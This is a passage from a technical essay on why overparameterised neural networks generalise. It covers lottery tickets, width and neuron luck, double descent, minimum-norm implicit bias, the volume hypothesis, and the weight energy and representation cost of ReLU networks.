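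If each neuron settles on one of the four centres at random, four neurons cover all of them with probability 4!/4⁴, or about 9%. The probability rises to 78% with ten neurons and 99% with twenty. Sarao Mannelli and colleagues cite a proof by Ben Arous and colleagues that a network's starting weights decide the outcome in this way, and that the chance of success improves exponentially with width. The proof applies when the clusters have no noise and the neurons have no biases. Under these conditions, a network never recovers from a start that leaves a centre uncovered.

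With noise and trainable biases, the starting weights no longer fully determine the result. Sarao Mannelli and colleagues found that wider networks still did better on average until the clusters overlapped too much for any network to separate them. They also placed three neurons on their correct centres and started the fourth at various angles from the remaining centre. At a high noise level, the fourth neuron found its centre from a considerably wider range of angles when the network was trained on easier examples first than when it was trained on the same examples in random order. So whether a neuron's start is "lucky" depends partly on the order of the training examples.

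In *Pareto Frontiers in Neural Feature Learning*, Edelman, Goel and colleagues (2023) made a similar argument using sparse parity, the kind of task on which Pearce and colleagues' network first memorised its examples. The answer depends on k of the n binary inputs, and the network has to discover which ones. This is hard because knowing fewer than k of the relevant values gives no information about the answer.

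Edelman and colleagues started each hidden neuron with connections to only a few randomly chosen inputs, then let all the weights change during training. A lucky neuron starts with connections to all the relevant inputs, so it needs far fewer examples to single them out. Suppose that two of twenty inputs matter and that each neuron starts with five connections. The chance that a given neuron is lucky is (5 · 4)/(20 · 19), or 1 in 19. The chance that no neuron is lucky is 58% with ten neurons and below 0.5% with a hundred. Extra width can therefore make up for having few training examples, and Edelman and colleagues proved this for networks with suitably sparse starting weights.

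Their experiments also cover the dense starting weights that people normally use, which their proofs do not. In about 200,000 training runs, with widths from 10 to 100,000 and between 100 and a million examples, wider networks succeeded more often and needed fewer examples and training steps. The pattern was similar for sparse and dense starting weights. At least for this task, the results contradict the old worry that a larger network needs more data.

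A lucky neuron in these experiments does much less than a winning ticket in Frankle and Carbin's sense. It helps the network identify the relevant inputs, but it can't compute their parity, just as no single ReLU neuron can compute XOR. The network still has to combine several neurons to do that.

In *It's Not a Lottery, It's a Race* (2026), Pinson replaces the lottery with a competition between neurons. As Martinelli and colleagues describe it, neurons race to learn a feature first, then the winner's output weights grow and the loss falls. The analysis assumes that the starting weights are vanishingly small and that each neuron stays active on the same examples throughout the period studied. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) proves a related result for modular addition, where the starting weights determine which of several competing frequencies wins.

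Small starting weights make the neurons nearly independent at first. If every weight is close to zero, so is the network's output, and the error on each example is almost exactly minus the correct answer. No neuron affects this error much, so each one learns almost as it would alone. Once some neurons have grown, they change the error for all the others, and the neurons no longer learn independently. The neuron-level lottery may therefore describe the start of training fairly well, even where it does not describe the rest.

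### One wide network against many narrow ones

If a wide network were just a parallel search, many narrow networks trained separately should together do about as well. Duzgun, Jelassi and Li (2024), in *How Does Overparameterization Affect Features?*, tested this with two image classifiers on CIFAR-10 and a small language model that judged how pairs of sentences relate. They trained narrow versions of each network from different random starts, using enough of them to match the wide network's parameter count, and joined the outputs of their last hidden layers. They tried to reproduce each neuron of the wide network as a weighted sum of the narrow networks' neurons. For comparison, they repeated this using the neurons of a second wide network trained from a different start.

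Networks half as wide as the original reproduced its features well. Below that width, the joined networks did worse than the second wide network, and the gap grew as they became narrower. A classifier trained on the joined features was also less accurate than one trained on the features of a single wide network. The wide network also could not fully reproduce the features of networks an eighth or a sixteenth of its width. But adding the features each lacked improved the accuracy of the narrow networks and not that of the wide one.

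Before training, the joined narrow networks could reproduce the wide network's features almost perfectly, so the wide network's advantage must have arisen during training and not from a better collection of random neurons.

Duzgun and colleagues built an artificial task to show how this can happen. Each input contains some noise and five signals, s₁ to s₅, each either +1 or −1. The correct label is the sign of s₁ + s₂ + s₃ · s₄ · s₅. A network can learn s₁ without the others, because detecting s₁ alone is enough to be right 75% of the time. But s₃, s₄ and s₅ are useful only together, so a network that detects only s₃ and s₄ does no better than guessing.

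At the start, only a few random neurons respond to each signal. A penalty on large weights gradually shrinks neurons that don't reduce the loss, and a neuron that stops responding rarely recovers. A very wide network starts with many neurons for each signal, so enough of them survive until all three signals become useful. Networks with 10,000 or more first-layer neurons reached 100% accuracy on new examples, while those with 100 reached about 74%, roughly what s₁ alone provides. Duzgun and colleagues trained 300 of these narrow networks, which together had as many first-layer neurons as a network of width 30,000, and none of them learned s₃, s₄ or s₅.

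In lottery terms, the narrow networks together had as many tickets as the wide one. Luck mattered, because a network needed neurons that happened to respond to the right signals, but those neurons all had to be in the same network. Duzgun and colleagues showed this by experiment and left a proof to later work. The task is also an extreme case, designed so that some features are useless on their own.

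### What pruning selects

Martinelli and colleagues give a simple reason why the hypothesis can hold even if the conjecture fails. Frankle and Carbin pruned a network after training had succeeded, deleting the weights that had ended up near zero, so they looked only at cases where the rest of the network had become unimportant by the end. The conjecture omits this condition and says that a good subset is sufficient from the start. In the five-neuron experiment, by contrast, nothing ensured that the additional neuron would become unimportant or take on a useful role.

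More recent work also casts doubt on the idea that a ticket is a particular set of connections. Bebchuk and Shavit (2026), in *Toy Combinatorial Interpretability Models Reveal Lottery Tickets in Early Feature Space*, studied small networks in which they could identify the pattern of weights that represents each feature. The winning tickets corresponded to patterns that were already close to their final form before training. Training completed some of these patterns and rejected others, more often in neurons where many features competed for space.

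Large networks contain sparse parts, or tickets, that can learn a task alone, and researchers can find them by pruning. But a ticket trains with every deleted weight held at zero. In the full network, those weights are active during training and influence whether the ticket's weights reach a solution, and which one.

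## 2019: why extra parameters need not lead to memorising

A 2016 experiment showed that ordinary image classifiers have more than enough weights to memorise their training examples. Yet when trained in the usual way, the same classifiers generalise, meaning they give mostly correct answers on new images.

### Fitting random labels

In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (2016), Zhang, Bengio and colleagues replaced the label of each of CIFAR-10's 50,000 training photographs with one of the ten classes at random. They then trained standard networks without changing any settings. A convolutional network with about 1.65 million weights learned all the random labels but scored 9.8% on test images, no better than guessing. With the true labels, the same network also fitted every training image but scored 86% on the test. Random labels lengthened training only by a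 small constant factor. On ImageNet, which has 1.28 million training images in 1,000 classes, a larger network learned 95% of the random labels.

Classical theory, such as Baum and Haussler's rule of ten examples per weight, explains good test results by limited capacity. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) points out that if these networks could in effect compute only simple functions, they should have had a high training error on random labels. Capacity also can't explain the difference between the two runs, because both used the same network and training method.

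Explicit regularisation, meaning measures that people add to discourage memorising, does not explain most of the network's accuracy. Adding a penalty on large weights and random cropping of the images raised accuracy from 86% to 89%, which is a useful gain.

Zhang and colleagues also showed that a network with one hidden layer and only 2n + d weights can memorise any labels on n different examples with d inputs each. All its ReLU neurons share the same input weights, chosen so that every example has a different weighted sum. Each neuron's bias makes it switch on just below one of these sums. In increasing order of their sums, each example therefore switches on one more neuron than the one before, and that neuron's output weight can correct the label without affecting earlier examples. The result is a lookup table with one neuron per example. Its training loss is zero, so the loss alone does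 not steer gradient descent away from it.

### Double descent

Belkin, Hsu and colleagues (2018), in *Reconciling modern machine learning practice and the bias-variance trade-off*, kept the training data fixed and varied the number of parameters. In their simplest networks, the hidden neurons had fixed random weights and only the output weights were trained. On 10,000 handwritten digits, the test error first fell as they added neurons and then rose, as the classical advice predicts. It peaked at 10,000 neurons, where the network was useless as a classifier. This was the interpolation threshold, the size at which the network could first fit every training example exactly. With still more neurons, the error fell again, to below the lowest error of any smaller network. This pattern of a fall, a rise and a second fall is known as double descent.

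Networks with trained hidden neurons behaved similarly. With 4,000 digits and ten outputs, the threshold was about 40,000 parameters, or roughly 50 hidden neurons.

Near the threshold, a network has very few ways to fit the examples exactly. Beyond it there are many, so the test error depends on which one training reaches. Belkin and colleagues suggest that training tends towards fits with small weights. A tendency to reach some fits rather than others, without being instructed to, is called an implicit bias. Vardi's survey *On the Implicit Bias in Deep-Learning Algorithms* (2022) describes the link between implicit bias and double descent as a belief rather than a proven result. For linear models, though, a few lines of algebra show where the bias comes from.

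### The fit with the smallest weights

Take a model with two weights and no hidden neurons, whose output is w₁x₁ + w₂x₂. If its only training example has inputs (1,1) and target 2, any two weights that add up to 2 fit it exactly, including (1,1), (2,0) and (−5,7).

The loss is ½(w₁ + w₂ − 2)², and its slope is w₁ + w₂ − 2 for both weights. Gradient descent therefore changes both weights by the same amount at every step. If they start at (0,0), they stay equal, and the only fit with equal weights is (1,1). The sum of the squared weights, or weight energy, is 2 at this fit and 4 at (2,0), which is another fit. Training reaches the fit with the least weight energy even though the loss has no term that penalises it.

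The same holds for any number of weights and examples. The slope for each weight is the error times its input, so every step adds multiples of the training inputs to the weights. Starting from zero, the final weights w are therefore a weighted sum of the training inputs. Any other exact fit has the form w + v, where v gives 0 on every training example. This means v is perpendicular to every training input, and so to w. By Pythagoras' theorem, the energy of the other fit is the energy of w plus the energy of v. In the example, (2,0) is (1,1) + (1,−1), and the energy of (2,0) is 4, the sum of the other two energies, 2 and 2.

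This result depends on starting at zero. If gradient descent starts at (1,−1) instead, it ends at (2,0), because training can't change the part of the weights that doesn't affect the outputs on the training examples.

Adding parameters can lower the energy of the best fit. In a model with only the first weight, that weight has to be 2, which gives an energy of 4. Adding the second weight lowers the minimum energy to 2. Setting a larger model's extra weights to zero always reproduces the smaller model's fit, so the larger model's lowest energy can't be higher.

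Another example shows why a low-energy fit may also predict better. Suppose the correct answer is x₁ + x₂. The model has two examples, (1, 1) with target 2 and (1, 1.1) with target 2.3, which should be 2.1.

| Inputs available | Lowest-energy exact fit | Energy | Answer on x₁ = 1, x₂ = −1 (correct: 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| x₁, x₂ | (−1, 3) | 10 | −4 |
| x₁, x₂, x₃ | about (0.99, 1.01, 0.20) | about 2.04 | about −0.02 |

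With two weights and two examples, there is only one exact fit. The examples barely differ in x₂, so the model needs large weights to fit the false difference between their labels. The second row adds an irrelevant input x₃, which is 0 in the first example and in the test input, and 1 in the second example. The third weight then fits most of the error. The model has still memorised the wrong label, and its answer for any new input with x₃ = 1 will be about 0.2 too high, but its other answers are nearly right. Researchers call this benign overfitting.

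Belkin and colleagues show the same effect with random ReLU neurons fitted to ten points on a curve. The rescaled norm of the output weights (the square root of their energy) was about 695 with 40 neurons and about 159 with 4,000. The curve fitted with 4,000 neurons was also visibly smoother.

### When there is no peak

In *Divergence at the Interpolation Threshold*, Schaeffer, Robertson and colleagues identify three conditions for the peak in linear regression. The training inputs must vary very little in some direction, the test inputs must vary more in that direction, and even the best possible linear model must leave some error on the training labels. All three hold in the first row of the table. With the correct label of 2.1, the two-weight fit would be exactly (1,1) and the problem would disappear. In the paper's experiments on real data, the peak shrank or vanished when any one condition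 was removed.

Some ways of training can also hide the peak. Belkin, Hsu and Xu (2019) report in *Two models of double descent for weak features* that penalising large weights by the right amount removes the double-descent shape. Stopping training when the test error stops improving has a similar effect. The peak is also narrow, so an experiment that tries only a few network sizes can miss it. Some large networks never reach the threshold. Belkin and colleagues estimate that fitting ImageNet exactly may take about a billion parameters, because it has about a million images and a thousand outputs. Many ImageNet networks at the time were smaller.

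### Where small norms stop explaining

Zhang and colleagues, who derived the minimum-norm result for stochastic gradient descent, warned against relying on it. Their linear fit to handwritten digits had a norm of about 220 and a test error of 1.2%. When they preprocessed the images with a wavelet transform, the norm rose to 390 and the error halved. The norms are not strictly comparable because the two fits used different inputs, but the smaller norm did not predict the lower error.

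Razin and Cohen (2020) raise a more fundamental objection in *Implicit Regularization in Deep Learning May Not Be Explainable by Norms*. They studied deep matrix factorisation, in which the product of several trainable matrices has to match the known entries of a table and training fills in the rest. For one such problem, they proved that every norm of the completed table grows without limit as the training loss goes to zero.

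A small table helps explain this. Its first row is an unknown number and 1, and its second row is 1 and 0.01. Filling the gap with 0 gives the smallest sum of squares. Filling it with 100 makes the table simpler in another sense, because the first row is then a hundred times the second and either row determines the other. As the known 0.01 shrinks towards 0, the number needed to keep the rows proportional grows without limit. A training method that is biased towards this kind of simplicity will therefore move away from small norms.

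Matrix factorisation has several layers but no ReLU, so the theorem doesn't show what norms do in ordinary networks. It does rule out norms as a universal explanation.

### A larger network that learns more of the rule

In a linear model the inputs are fixed, whereas a network with trained hidden neurons must also learn which patterns to detect. In *Why do Larger Models Generalize Better?*, Brutzkus and Globerson (2018) studied a task in which extra width helps the network learn these patterns.

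Brutzkus and Globerson began with plain XOR, where each input is 1 or −1 and the output should be positive when the two inputs agree and negative when they differ. Their network has k neurons that add to the output and k that subtract from it. It has no biases, and only its input weights are trained. Two neurons of each kind are the fewest that can solve the task. As in the noisy XOR task of Sarao Mannelli and colleagues, the neurons have to cover all four patterns. Since (1,1) and (−1,−1) are opposites, each adding neuron starts out responding to exactly one of them, and each subtracting neuron to exactly one of the other two. When k = 2, a random start therefore covers all four patterns only a quarter of the time. Brutzkus and Globerson proved that gradient descent gets at least one input wrong in at least 75% of starts when k = 2, and that it succeeds in over 99% when k is above 16.

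Plain XOR has only four inputs, and all of them are in the training set, so it can't test generalisation. Brutzkus and Globerson therefore moved to XOR detection. Each input is now a list of pairs, and the answer is positive if at least one pair agrees. Every neuron computes its value on each pair and passes on the largest. Two neurons of each kind are again enough:

- adding neurons with input weights (3,3) and (−3,−3)
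- subtracting neurons with input weights (1,−1) and (−1,1)

An agreeing pair contributes 6, and the subtracting neurons can remove at most 4. Without an agreeing pair, the adding neurons stay at 0 and the output is negative.

Suppose every positive training example contains all four kinds of pair, and every negative one contains both kinds of disagreeing pair. A network can classify all of these correctly by detecting (1,1) and ignoring (−1,−1), but it will then misclassify a new list whose only agreeing pairs are (−1,−1). Brutzkus and Globerson proved that a network with k = 2 reaches zero training error but learns an incomplete rule with a probability of at least about 69%. With k of 120 or more, the network learns the complete rule with a probability of over 99%.

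If 98% of the examples in each class are all-inclusive, the large network needs at most two examples to get below 0.5% error with 95% confidence, while the small one needs at least 129. If the share is 70% or less, the theorem does not guarantee that the large network needs fewer examples. In experiments with more varied training sets, wider networks still had lower test error, even among runs that had reached zero training error.

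However, this does not solve the puzzle of the random labels. There are only four kinds of pair, so a network of this design can fit arbitrary labels on at most 15 examples, however wide it is. The large network generalised well partly because it could memorise little. It was over-parameterised for the task, and its extra neurons helped it find parts of the rule that were not needed to fit the training examples.

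Brutzkus and Globerson also tested the idea on handwritten digits. They trained a network with 120 filters (neurons applied at every position of the image), grouped these into four clusters, and built a four-filter network from the cluster centres. They then trained only the small network's output layer and filter biases. It was nearly as accurate as the large network, and more accurate than four-filter networks trained from random starts. Four filters were therefore almost enough to represent the large network's solution, but training a four-filter network directly didn't find it.

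### From stored examples to general features

In *Superposition, Memorization, and Double Descent*, Henighan, Carter and colleagues (2023) examined the inside of a small network to see what memorising looks like. Its inputs had 10,000 features, each nonzero only once in a thousand examples. The network had to compress each input into two numbers and reconstruct it. Two numbers can't hold 10,000 features, so the network was far too small for its task. The researchers varied the amount of data.

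With few training examples, the network gave each one its own direction in the two-dimensional hidden space, and the examples formed a regular polygon. The directions of the features showed no visible pattern. With many examples, the network learned general features instead of storing examples. It represented five of the features as a pentagon and largely ignored the other 9,995. With intermediate numbers of examples, the arrangement was messy, and the test loss rose before it fell, as in double descent.

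Two outside researchers repeated the experiment and described their results in comments published with it. Marius Hobbhahn found the same effect with fewer and less sparse features. Adam Jermyn found the same three stages, but general features appeared at about 20,000 examples in his networks, compared with about 5,000 in the original, and nobody could explain the difference. Jermyn also found that changing how often features occurred moved the transition, while changing the penalty on large weights did not. General features appeared once the data contained each feature about ten times, though the pattern was less clean with more hidden neurons.

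A network can also store examples and learn general features at the same time. When Jermyn repeated one example five times in a set of 30,000, the network learned four of the five general features and stored the repeated example in place of the fifth. Schaeffer and colleagues add that features tied to single examples often generalise. For example, the weights of the minimum-norm fit are a weighted sum of the training inputs, yet it can still predict well. An interpretability researcher who finds traces of individual training examples in a network therefore can't conclude from this alone that the network will fail on new ones.

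### Counting the weight settings

A rival account gives the training method a much smaller role. Many weight settings can make a network compute the same function. Valle-Pérez, Camargo and Louis argue in *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions* (2018) that simple functions have vastly more of these settings than complicated ones. If so, almost any method that finds an exact fit will probably find a simple one. In 2022, Chiang and colleagues called a version of this the volume hypothesis, which holds that among the weight settings that fit the training data, those that generalise well fill far more of the space than those that generalise badly.

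The XOR network with a hundred hidden neurons can show where such a bias comes from. It has 401 parameters. Suppose each can be any whole number from −4 to 5, which gives ten possible values. The network computes XOR if the four parameters of each of two neurons and the output bias have the right values, and the output weights of the other 98 neurons are 0. That fixes 107 parameters and leaves the other 294 free to take any value, so at least one setting in 10¹⁰⁷ computes XOR. A function that needs all hundred neurons, with an exact value for every parameter, has only as many settings as there are ways to order the neurons. That is about 10¹⁵⁸ of the 10⁴⁰¹ possible settings, or one in 10²⁴³.

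In 2024, Buzaglo and colleagues, and Berchenko in a paper at the AAAI conference on artificial intelligence, used this kind of counting to develop a theory of learning by random guessing. *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis* (Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko, 2026) summarises the argument. The learner draws random weights until a setting fits all the training examples. If a random setting computes the correct function with probability p, this takes no more than about 1/p draws on average. That limits how many wrong functions could fit by luck, so the number of examples needed to exclude them grows only with the logarithm of 1/p. That logarithm is about 246 for XOR in the count above, compared with 923 for a function that requires one exact setting of all 401 parameters.

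The counting argument does not work as it stands when weights vary continuously, because a random weight is then never exactly 0. Madhow and Wang (2026), in *Deep lifts*, fix this by allowing every weight to vary a little around a suitable value. Their network has width W and depth D, and its weights are drawn at random from all those that fit n examples. If a small network of width w and depth d can explain the data, the error on new examples is at most about wdWD/n, leaving out constants and logarithms. A bound based on all the weights is about W²D/n. For a small network of width 5 and depth 2 inside one of width 1,000, the new bound is 100 times lower. A version of the theorem also covers data with some wrong labels.

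This is good evidence that spare capacity can be fairly harmless even without gradient descent. But the bound still grows with W, so it doesn't explain why wider networks often do better.

Whether simple functions dominate also depends on how the random weights are drawn. In *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*, Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2023) describe a "chaotic" regime in which the preference for simple functions breaks down. Networks reach this regime with settings and activation functions that people rarely use. They also note that simplicity can be harmful, as when a network learns a shortcut that works on the training sample but fails elsewhere.

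### Sampling networks at random

Researchers have tested the volume hypothesis by comparing gradient descent with guessing weights at random. Chiang and colleagues found that the two methods gave similar accuracy, which suggested that gradient descent added little. Peleg and Hein (2024), in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*, traced this result to the starting weights. On 16 images of the digits 0 and 7, randomly guessed networks that fitted all of them averaged 82.8% accuracy on new images, and gradient descent averaged 83.6% from the large starting weights that Chiang and colleagues had used. With such large weights, the loss is already tiny once the network classifies every training image correctly, so training practically stops there. From standard starting weights, gradient descent reached 96.3%.

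Peleg and Hein then varied the size of the networks. Extra width improved the networks trained by gradient descent but made little difference to the guessed ones, so the benefit of width came from training. Extra depth hurt both. In *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?*, Alexander, Ran-Milo and colleagues (2025) proved that guessing gets worse with width in matrix factorisation but found that it gets better with depth, so the effect of depth evidently depends on the kind of network.

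There is also evidence on the other side. *Sharp Minima Can Generalize* (Fan, Sandlund and Ko, 2025) discusses earlier experiments that added wrongly labelled examples to the training data to produce solutions that fit the original data but generalise badly. These solutions occupied much smaller volumes than the solutions training normally finds, which would explain why they never appear in practice. Pakman and colleagues describe 2026 work in which Yang and colleagues estimated how many weight settings reach each level of accuracy. In many cases, typical settings with a low training loss generalised about as well as carefully trained networks, or better.

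Pakman and colleagues noticed that Peleg and Hein had used at most 32 training examples, while Yang and colleagues had used many more. To cover the range between, they used a random walk steered away from accuracies it had already visited often, which let them count even very rare networks. Each weight was either 1 or −1. The table gives the test accuracy of their basic network. The figures under "random" are the typical accuracy of all weight settings that fit the training data.

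| Training images | Digits, random | Digits, gradient descent | Clothing, random | Clothing, gradient descent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 28.5% | 58.7% | 31.7% | 58.8% |
| 300 | 66.6% | 83.2% | 62.1% | 76.5% |
| 600 | 75.0% | 88.5% | 67.3% | 76.4% |

Pakman and colleagues conclude that the advantage of gradient descent generally shrinks as the data grow. On the digits, it fell from 30 to 13.5 percentage points, but both methods also make fewer mistakes with more data, which leaves less room for a gap. Random networks made 1.7 times as many mistakes as trained ones with 30 digits and 2.2 times as many with 600. On the pictures of clothing, the ratio fell from about 1.7 to 1.4. The claim that the two methods converge is therefore convincing for the clothing but doubtful for the digits. Using 600 images and two-valued weights is also far from ordinary practice.

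Still, 75% is far above chance for ten classes, and it comes only from the network's design and the requirement to fit 600 images. The volume account seems to explain much of why networks don't just memorise. Gradient descent also contributes, and in Peleg and Hein's experiments it explains the benefit of extra width.

### How much of this is special to neural networks

Wilson argues in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (2025) that none of these effects required a new theory of generalisation. Double descent also occurs in simple linear models, and so does benign overfitting, as the example with the wrong label shows. He explains the effects together using the idea of a soft inductive bias, which gives a model a preference among the functions that fit the data instead of limiting which functions it can compute. On this view, a flexible model with a preference for simple fits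 can handle both simple and complicated data.

Wilson accepts that deep learning is distinctive in other ways, and XOR detection suggests one. The outcome in that task depended on which patterns the hidden neurons learned to detect, whereas a linear model with fixed inputs does not learn which patterns to detect. A preference for simple or low-energy fits also need not favour using few parts. In the example with one training point, the fit (2,0) used only one weight but had twice the energy of (1,1), which used both.

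## 2020: why a simple solution need not use few neurons

Splitting a computation among several hidden neurons need not change the weight energy, unlike splitting it among the weights of a linear model. In *Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent for Wide Two-layer Neural Networks*, Chizat and Bach (2020) proved that a very wide network trained to classify ends up, under certain conditions, with the best classifier its weight energy allows, in a sense explained below. Their result doesn't limit how many neurons share the computation, and the energy of a single neuron shows why.

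### The energy of one neuron

A ReLU neuron with output weight a and input weights w adds a · relu(w·x) to the output. Write |w| for the length of w, the square root of the sum of its squares. The neuron's weight energy is then a² + |w|². Since (|a| − |w|)² cannot be negative, expanding it gives

a² + |w|² ≥ 2|a||w|

with equality when |a| = |w|. Call |a||w| the neuron's strength. Doubling a neuron's input weights and bias while halving its output weight changes neither its strength nor what it computes, because doubling a ReLU's input doubles its output. Every neuron can therefore reach equality by rescaling, and its least energy is twice its strength.

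A neuron with an output weight of 2 and input weights of length 2 has a strength of 4 and an energy of 8. We can replace it with four copies, halving all the weights and the bias in each. Each copy supplies a quarter of the original output and has an energy of 1 + 1 = 2, so the total energy is still 8. The same works for any number of copies k if we divide the weights and biases by √k. Splitting the output unevenly needs no more energy, provided the strengths add up to 4.

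If the copies keep the old input weights and split only the output weight, each has an energy of 0.25 + 4, and the total rises to 17. A penalty on weight energy would then rescale the copies until their input and output weights matched, which brings the total back to 8. It would not merge them, because merging would not lower the total further.

### Few directions, any number of neurons

Merging does save energy when neurons point in different directions. Suppose two neurons have output weights of 1 and input weights (1,0) and (0,1), and all the training inputs are positive, so both neurons are always on. A single neuron with input weights (1,1) and an output weight of 1 gives the same outputs on these examples. Its strength is √2 (about 1.41), while the pair's total strength is 2. Favouring low energy therefore tends to reduce the number of different directions, but not the number of neurons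 that share a direction.

Even the pressure to use few directions can be weak. In *How do infinite width bounded norm networks look in function space?*, Savarese, Evron and colleagues (2019) studied networks with one hidden layer of any width and left the biases out of the energy. For any N training examples, some least-energy solution uses at most N + 1 neurons, but others with the same energy can use many more.

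For networks with a single input, Savarese and colleagues proved that the least total strength needed to draw a curve equals the total amount by which its slope changes (unless the slopes at the two ends add up to something larger). A curve that bends from slope 0 to slope 1 at one point needs one neuron of strength 1. A curve that makes the same turn in a hundred small bends needs a hundred neurons of strength 0.01, which also total 1. If all the bends lie between two neighbouring training points, both curves can fit the data equally well.

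They also trained networks of 20 and 100 neurons on the same ten points with a very small energy penalty. Both networks reached the lowest possible total strength, 4.35, but their curves differed, and some bends that were abrupt in one were gradual in the other.

Penalising the biases as well can break such ties. *ReLU Neural Networks with Linear Layers are Biased Towards Single- and Multi-Index Models* (2023) reports that, for networks with one input, the least-energy curve through the data is then unique, which it need not be if the biases are unpenalised. The merging argument explains why. When the bias is counted as one more input weight, neurons that bend at different places have different directions, so merging them lowers the energy. Exact copies still have the same direction, so using several instead of one merged neuron adds no energy.

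### Longer chains

The inequality for a neuron concerns two weights in a row, one on the way in and one on the way out. Consider a chain of L weights instead, each multiplying the result of the one before. If their product is s, the average of their squares is at least s^(2/L), so the chain's energy is at least L · s^(2/L), with equality when all the weights have the same size. If k separate chains each supply an equal share of a total strength c, their least energy is

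k · L · (c/k)^(2/L) = L · c^(2/L) · k^(1 − 2/L)

The table gives this energy for c = 1.

| Weights per chain | One chain | Four chains | A hundred chains |
|---|---|---|---|
| L = 1 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.01 |
| L = 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| L = 3 | 3 | about 4.76 | about 13.9 |

Splitting the strength across several chains lowers the energy when each chain has one weight, as in the linear model. With two weights per chain, splitting makes no difference. With three or more, it raises the energy, so the energy is lowest when one chain has all the strength.

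Separate chains are an unusual architecture, so their tendency towards small circuits may not hold for deep networks in general. In an ordinary dense network, every neuron in a layer connects to every neuron in the next, and the penalty for spreading a computation across many neurons is smaller.

A network with two hidden layers of four neurons each can have four weights of 1/2 from the input, sixteen weights of 1/4 between the hidden layers, and four weights of 1/2 to the output. For an input of 1, each neuron in the first hidden layer has the value 1/2. Each neuron in the second receives 4 · 1/4 · 1/2 = 1/2, and the output is 4 · 1/2 · 1/2 = 1. Each layer of weights has an energy of 1, so the total is 3, the same as for a single chain, even though all eight hidden neurons contribute equally. Four separate chains with the same eight neurons would need an energy of 4.76.

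In a dense network of any depth, splitting a hidden neuron into k copies and dividing each copy's incoming and outgoing weights by √k leaves the energy unchanged. The extra energy in the bottom row of the table comes from keeping the chains separate.

### What depth does penalise

The representation cost of a function is the least energy with which a network can compute it. *Feature Learning in L2-regularized DNNs* (2022) defines it for dense deep networks of given widths, while *Bottleneck Structure in Learned Features* (2023) lets the layers have any finite width. Neither definition adds a penalty for each neuron.

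A deep network without ReLU amounts to a single matrix, which passes on independent patterns whose strengths are the matrix's singular values. The least energy is exactly L times the sum of the singular values, each raised to the power 2/L. When L is above 2, concentrating the same total strength in fewer patterns lowers this energy. The number of neurons carrying each pattern does not affect it, so the dense network above, which passes on a single pattern of strength 1, has a least energy of 3 at any width.

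*ReLU Neural Networks with Linear Layers are Biased Towards Single- and Multi-Index Models* studies networks that are closer to ordinary deep networks, with one ReLU layer and several layers that only multiply and add. Here too, the added depth introduces a penalty on singular values. This penalty favours functions that depend on only a few combinations of the inputs, but any number of ReLU neurons can take the same combination as input.

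Ongie and Parhi (2026), in *Representation Costs in Data Science*, extended the theory to ordinary deep ReLU networks with an energy penalty. They proved that with more than two layers of weights, and at least two inputs and two outputs, some pairs of functions have a mixture with a higher representation cost than either function alone. This resembles the bottom row of the table, where four chains at quarter strength have a higher cost than one at full strength. The result also means that representation cost does not behave like a norm, which Ongie and Parhi connect to the doubts about norm-based explanations described in the previous section.

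Their results concern the solutions with the lowest penalised loss and do not show whether training finds them. Without an explicit penalty, the solution that training finds also depends on the loss function. Woodworth, Gunasekar and colleagues (2020), in *Kernel and Rich Regimes in Overparametrized Models*, studied networks made of separate chains of D weights, with one pair of chains for each input. An explicit energy penalty and training on the logistic loss, which is common in classification, both lead to the power 2/D in the formula above. But under the squared loss, gradient descent from very small weights minimised the plain sum of the strengths at every depth from two upwards, so the extra pressure towards few chains disappeared. Woodworth and colleagues call this surprising.

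### What training does with the shares

We can calculate how training divides strength between two chains that read the same input if all the weights within a chain are equal, the steps are very small and there is no penalty. Both chains receive the same error signal, and a chain of strength s grows at a rate proportional to s^(2 − 2/L). The table shows two chains growing from strengths of 0.01 and 0.02 until their strengths add up to 1.

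| Weights per chain | Growth rate | Final strengths |
|---|---|---|
| L = 1 | the same for both chains | 0.495 and 0.505 |
| L = 2 | proportional to s | 0.33 and 0.67 |
| L = 3 | proportional to s^(4/3) | about 0.12 and 0.88 |

With one weight per chain, the initial difference between the chains hardly matters. With two weights per chain, the chains keep their original ratio of one to two, even under an energy penalty, because the penalty shrinks both by the same proportion. With three, the stronger chain grows disproportionately.

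If the two chains start with equal strengths, however, they stay equal at every depth. For L = 3, an equal division has the highest energy. Gradient descent may therefore keep using both chains even when a single chain would have lower energy.

### The widest margin

Chizat and Bach considered classification with two classes, labelled 1 and −1. The margin on an example is the network's output times the label, so it is positive when the answer is right and larger when the network is more decisive. The logistic loss on an example is log(1 + e^(−margin)), which keeps falling as the margin grows but never reaches 0. Once the network classifies every training example correctly, making its weights larger lowers the loss further, so the weights grow without end. The way their total strength divides among the different directions can still converge.

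Chizat and Bach proved that, for a very wide network with one hidden layer, this division gives the largest possible worst-case margin for a given total strength, provided the division converges. Since the least energy needed for a given total strength is twice that strength, this margin is also the largest possible for a given energy.

In a small example, the inputs x = 1 and x = −1 have the labels 1 and −1. The network has no biases and a total strength of 1. Neurons that compute relu(x) and add to the output have a combined strength of p, and neurons that compute relu(−x) and subtract from it have the remaining 1 − p. The outputs are p on the positive example and −(1 − p) on the negative one, so the margins are p and 1 − p. The smaller margin is largest when p is 1/2, so each direction gets half the strength. That half could come from one neuron, or from fifty neurons with a strength of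 1/100 each.

The theorem requires an infinitely wide network whose neurons start out pointing in every direction. Chizat and Bach also assume that the division of strength settles, which they could not prove, and they do not know how long this takes. The main proof requires a smooth activation function, such as the square of a ReLU. It covers ReLU itself only under an extra assumption, which they describe as arguably too strong.

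Their experiments suggest that the theory is still a fair guide to finite ReLU networks. They trained networks with 1,000 hidden neurons on points from nine clusters, each randomly assigned to a class. Only two of the inputs were relevant. When they trained both layers, the class boundaries were made of straight pieces, as one would expect if the network relied on a few directions. When they trained only the output weights, the boundaries were smooth. With more inputs, most of them irrelevant, networks with both layers trained made fewer errors on new points than those with only the output weights trained.

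### Large and small starting weights

A network whose hidden neurons hardly move during training cannot reduce the number of directions it uses. Whether the neurons move depends on the size of the starting weights.

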